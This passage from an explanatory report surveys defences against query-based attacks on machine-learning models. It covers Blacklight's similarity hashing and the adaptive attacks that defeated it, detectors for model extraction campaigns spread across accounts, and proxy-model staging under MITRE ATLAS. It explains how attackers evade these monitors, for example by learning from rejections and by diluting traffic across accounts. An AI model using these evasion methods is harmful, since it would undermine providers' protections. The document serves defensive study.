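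An adversary with many accounts can spread similar queries across them so that no single account sends enough to be detected. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares queries across all accounts. It calculates a set of short codes, called hashes, from segments of each image. Slightly different images share most of their hashes, and nobody can recover the pixels from a hash. If a new image shares too many hashes with an earlier one, the system refuses to classify it.

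Blacklight detected all five types of attack tested, usually within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. Against the earlier detector by Chen and colleagues, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that an adversary can learn from a rejection that two queries were too similar. Their method uses early rejections to estimate how different the queries must be, then adjusts the search to stay just beyond that distance. The independence assumption in the example above fails because an adversary who learns from each rejection becomes harder to detect.

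They tested six attacks on four defences, including the two described here. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99% or more of the time. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the success rate of Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of about 10,600 queries. HopSkipJump's success rate rose from 0% to 50%, and the other four attacks reached between 38% and 93%. Making Blacklight stricter increased the number of queries, but the extra queries would have cost only $1 to $18.

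The team didn't need to adapt the attacks for the account-based detector. The standard versions needed fewer than 25 accounts, and in one case only two. Some of these attacks could succeed with any wrong answer or used scores, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the hundreds of accounts in the original test.

Newer detectors use more than similarity. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) builds a graph of how queries relate to earlier ones, and reports more robust detection than Blacklight. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also looks at the order of the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern. A security camera also sends many similar images, but their scores don't depend on one another. Checking for the pattern lets the detector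 flag images that are less similar without as many false alarms. The detector also keeps part of its similarity test random and secret.

Lee and colleagues report detecting up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. Their detector also withstood the adaptive method by Feng and colleagues. This is progress, but a 6% false-positive rate could still overwhelm a large provider. If 10 in 100,000 query sequences were attacks, the detector would flag about 6,000 innocent sequences along with the 10 attacks. Lee and colleagues also tested the detector themselves, as Blacklight's designers had tested theirs before other researchers defeated it.

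### Detecting extraction from language models

Someone copying a language model doesn't have to send similar queries, and any single question may look ordinary. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore tests batches of traffic. It represents a batch that contains an attack as the mixture

(1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a

where P_b is the usual distribution of queries, P_a is the attacker's, and ρ is the attacker's share. The detector tries to tell this mixture from P_b alone, which becomes harder as ρ falls.

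Khilar studied campaigns spread over 50 accounts, each about as active as a typical user. The tests used real chatbot conversations and assumed that payment details and internet addresses no longer linked the accounts. Detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. The most robust detector looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. The table shows how often that detector raised an alarm in a final test on 17 weeks of conversations that Khilar hadn't used in designing it.

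| Activity | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Extraction using maths questions from a public dataset | 100% |
| The same, with half the questions replaced by ordinary users' prompts | 57% |
| Extraction using real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 4% |
| Harmless testing of the model on a maths benchmark from ten accounts | 100% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.9% |

The detector can't distinguish extraction from a customer's harmless evaluation, because both produce the same change in topics.

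Khilar shows that this problem limits any detector that relies on queries alone. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, a group of ordinary users behaves exactly like the campaign. A detector that catches the campaign with probability β also flags that group with probability β, which produces false alarms in at least πβ of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

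β ≤ α/π

With α = 1% and π = 20%, the detector catches the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. Campaigns that forward real customers' requests may come close to this case, but Khilar did not simulate one.

Other results also suggest caution. An adversary who increased the traffic slowly, while the detector was still learning what was normal, cut detection from 98% to 32%. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no detector sensitive and reliable enough to use when the share was 2.5% or less. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

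Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected one. This result comes from one small student model and one maths benchmark. It also concerns an adversary who wants a capable copy, and someone who needs only a rough proxy may be able to accept a smaller improvement.

Query monitoring is more promising as a supplement to other evidence. When Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, the same analysis identified 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, but it also assumed ideal thresholds and a known campaign size. A provider can also slow down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether the work moves to other accounts. This caught every simulated campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged legitimate teams that switch accounts when one becomes slow.

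Similar difficulties arise when people split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that detectors that examined one prompt at a time missed such attacks, while defences that kept a history showed promise.

### When the first visible step is the attack

None of these detectors can catch an adversary who crafts an input on a proxy model built from public data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining their detector with training that makes the model more robust to transferred inputs. Against offline preparation, a defender can only limit what the adversary obtains beforehand or make the model withstand the input when it arrives. AI Attack Staging happens between these two points, often where the defender cannot observe it.

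A system can withstand an adversarial input even if the input fools one of its models. MITRE describes a 2022 incident in which phishing websites displayed altered brand logos that fooled the model checking whether a page looked like a known brand. Other parts of the detection system flagged the sites, so the company didn't have to know how the attackers had prepared the logos. This protection depends on the other components checking different features, because similar models may fail on the same input.

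### The value of naming hidden steps

A good reason to keep hidden steps in the matrix is that defenders can carry them out themselves. A company can ask a red team to build one proxy from its public papers, another from API queries, and a third with full access to the model, and then compare how often inputs crafted on each one fool the production system. If the proxy built from public papers works nearly as well as the one built with full access, withholding further details will probably achieve little, and the company should focus on making the model more robust. The team could repeat the test after each change.

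MITRE has built tools for this kind of exercise. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Fact Sheet*, the ATLAS team released two plugins in early 2023 that added ATLAS techniques to CALDERA, a program that imitates attackers. One of MITRE's mitigations is to run red-team exercises with realistic digital and physical evasion attacks. MITRE links this mitigation to Evade AI Model but not to Craft Adversarial Data or Create Proxy AI Model, although a team has to craft an input before testing it.

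Knowing about hidden steps also helps investigators after an attack. If an adversarial input arrives and the logs contain no earlier queries searching for one, the adversary may have used a proxy, a public model or a stolen copy, and the company should check whether its own model has leaked. The lack of queries is only weak evidence of this, because the adversary may have spread them over many accounts or sent them before the oldest surviving log. Blacklight, for example, is designed to clear its record of past queries every day or two.
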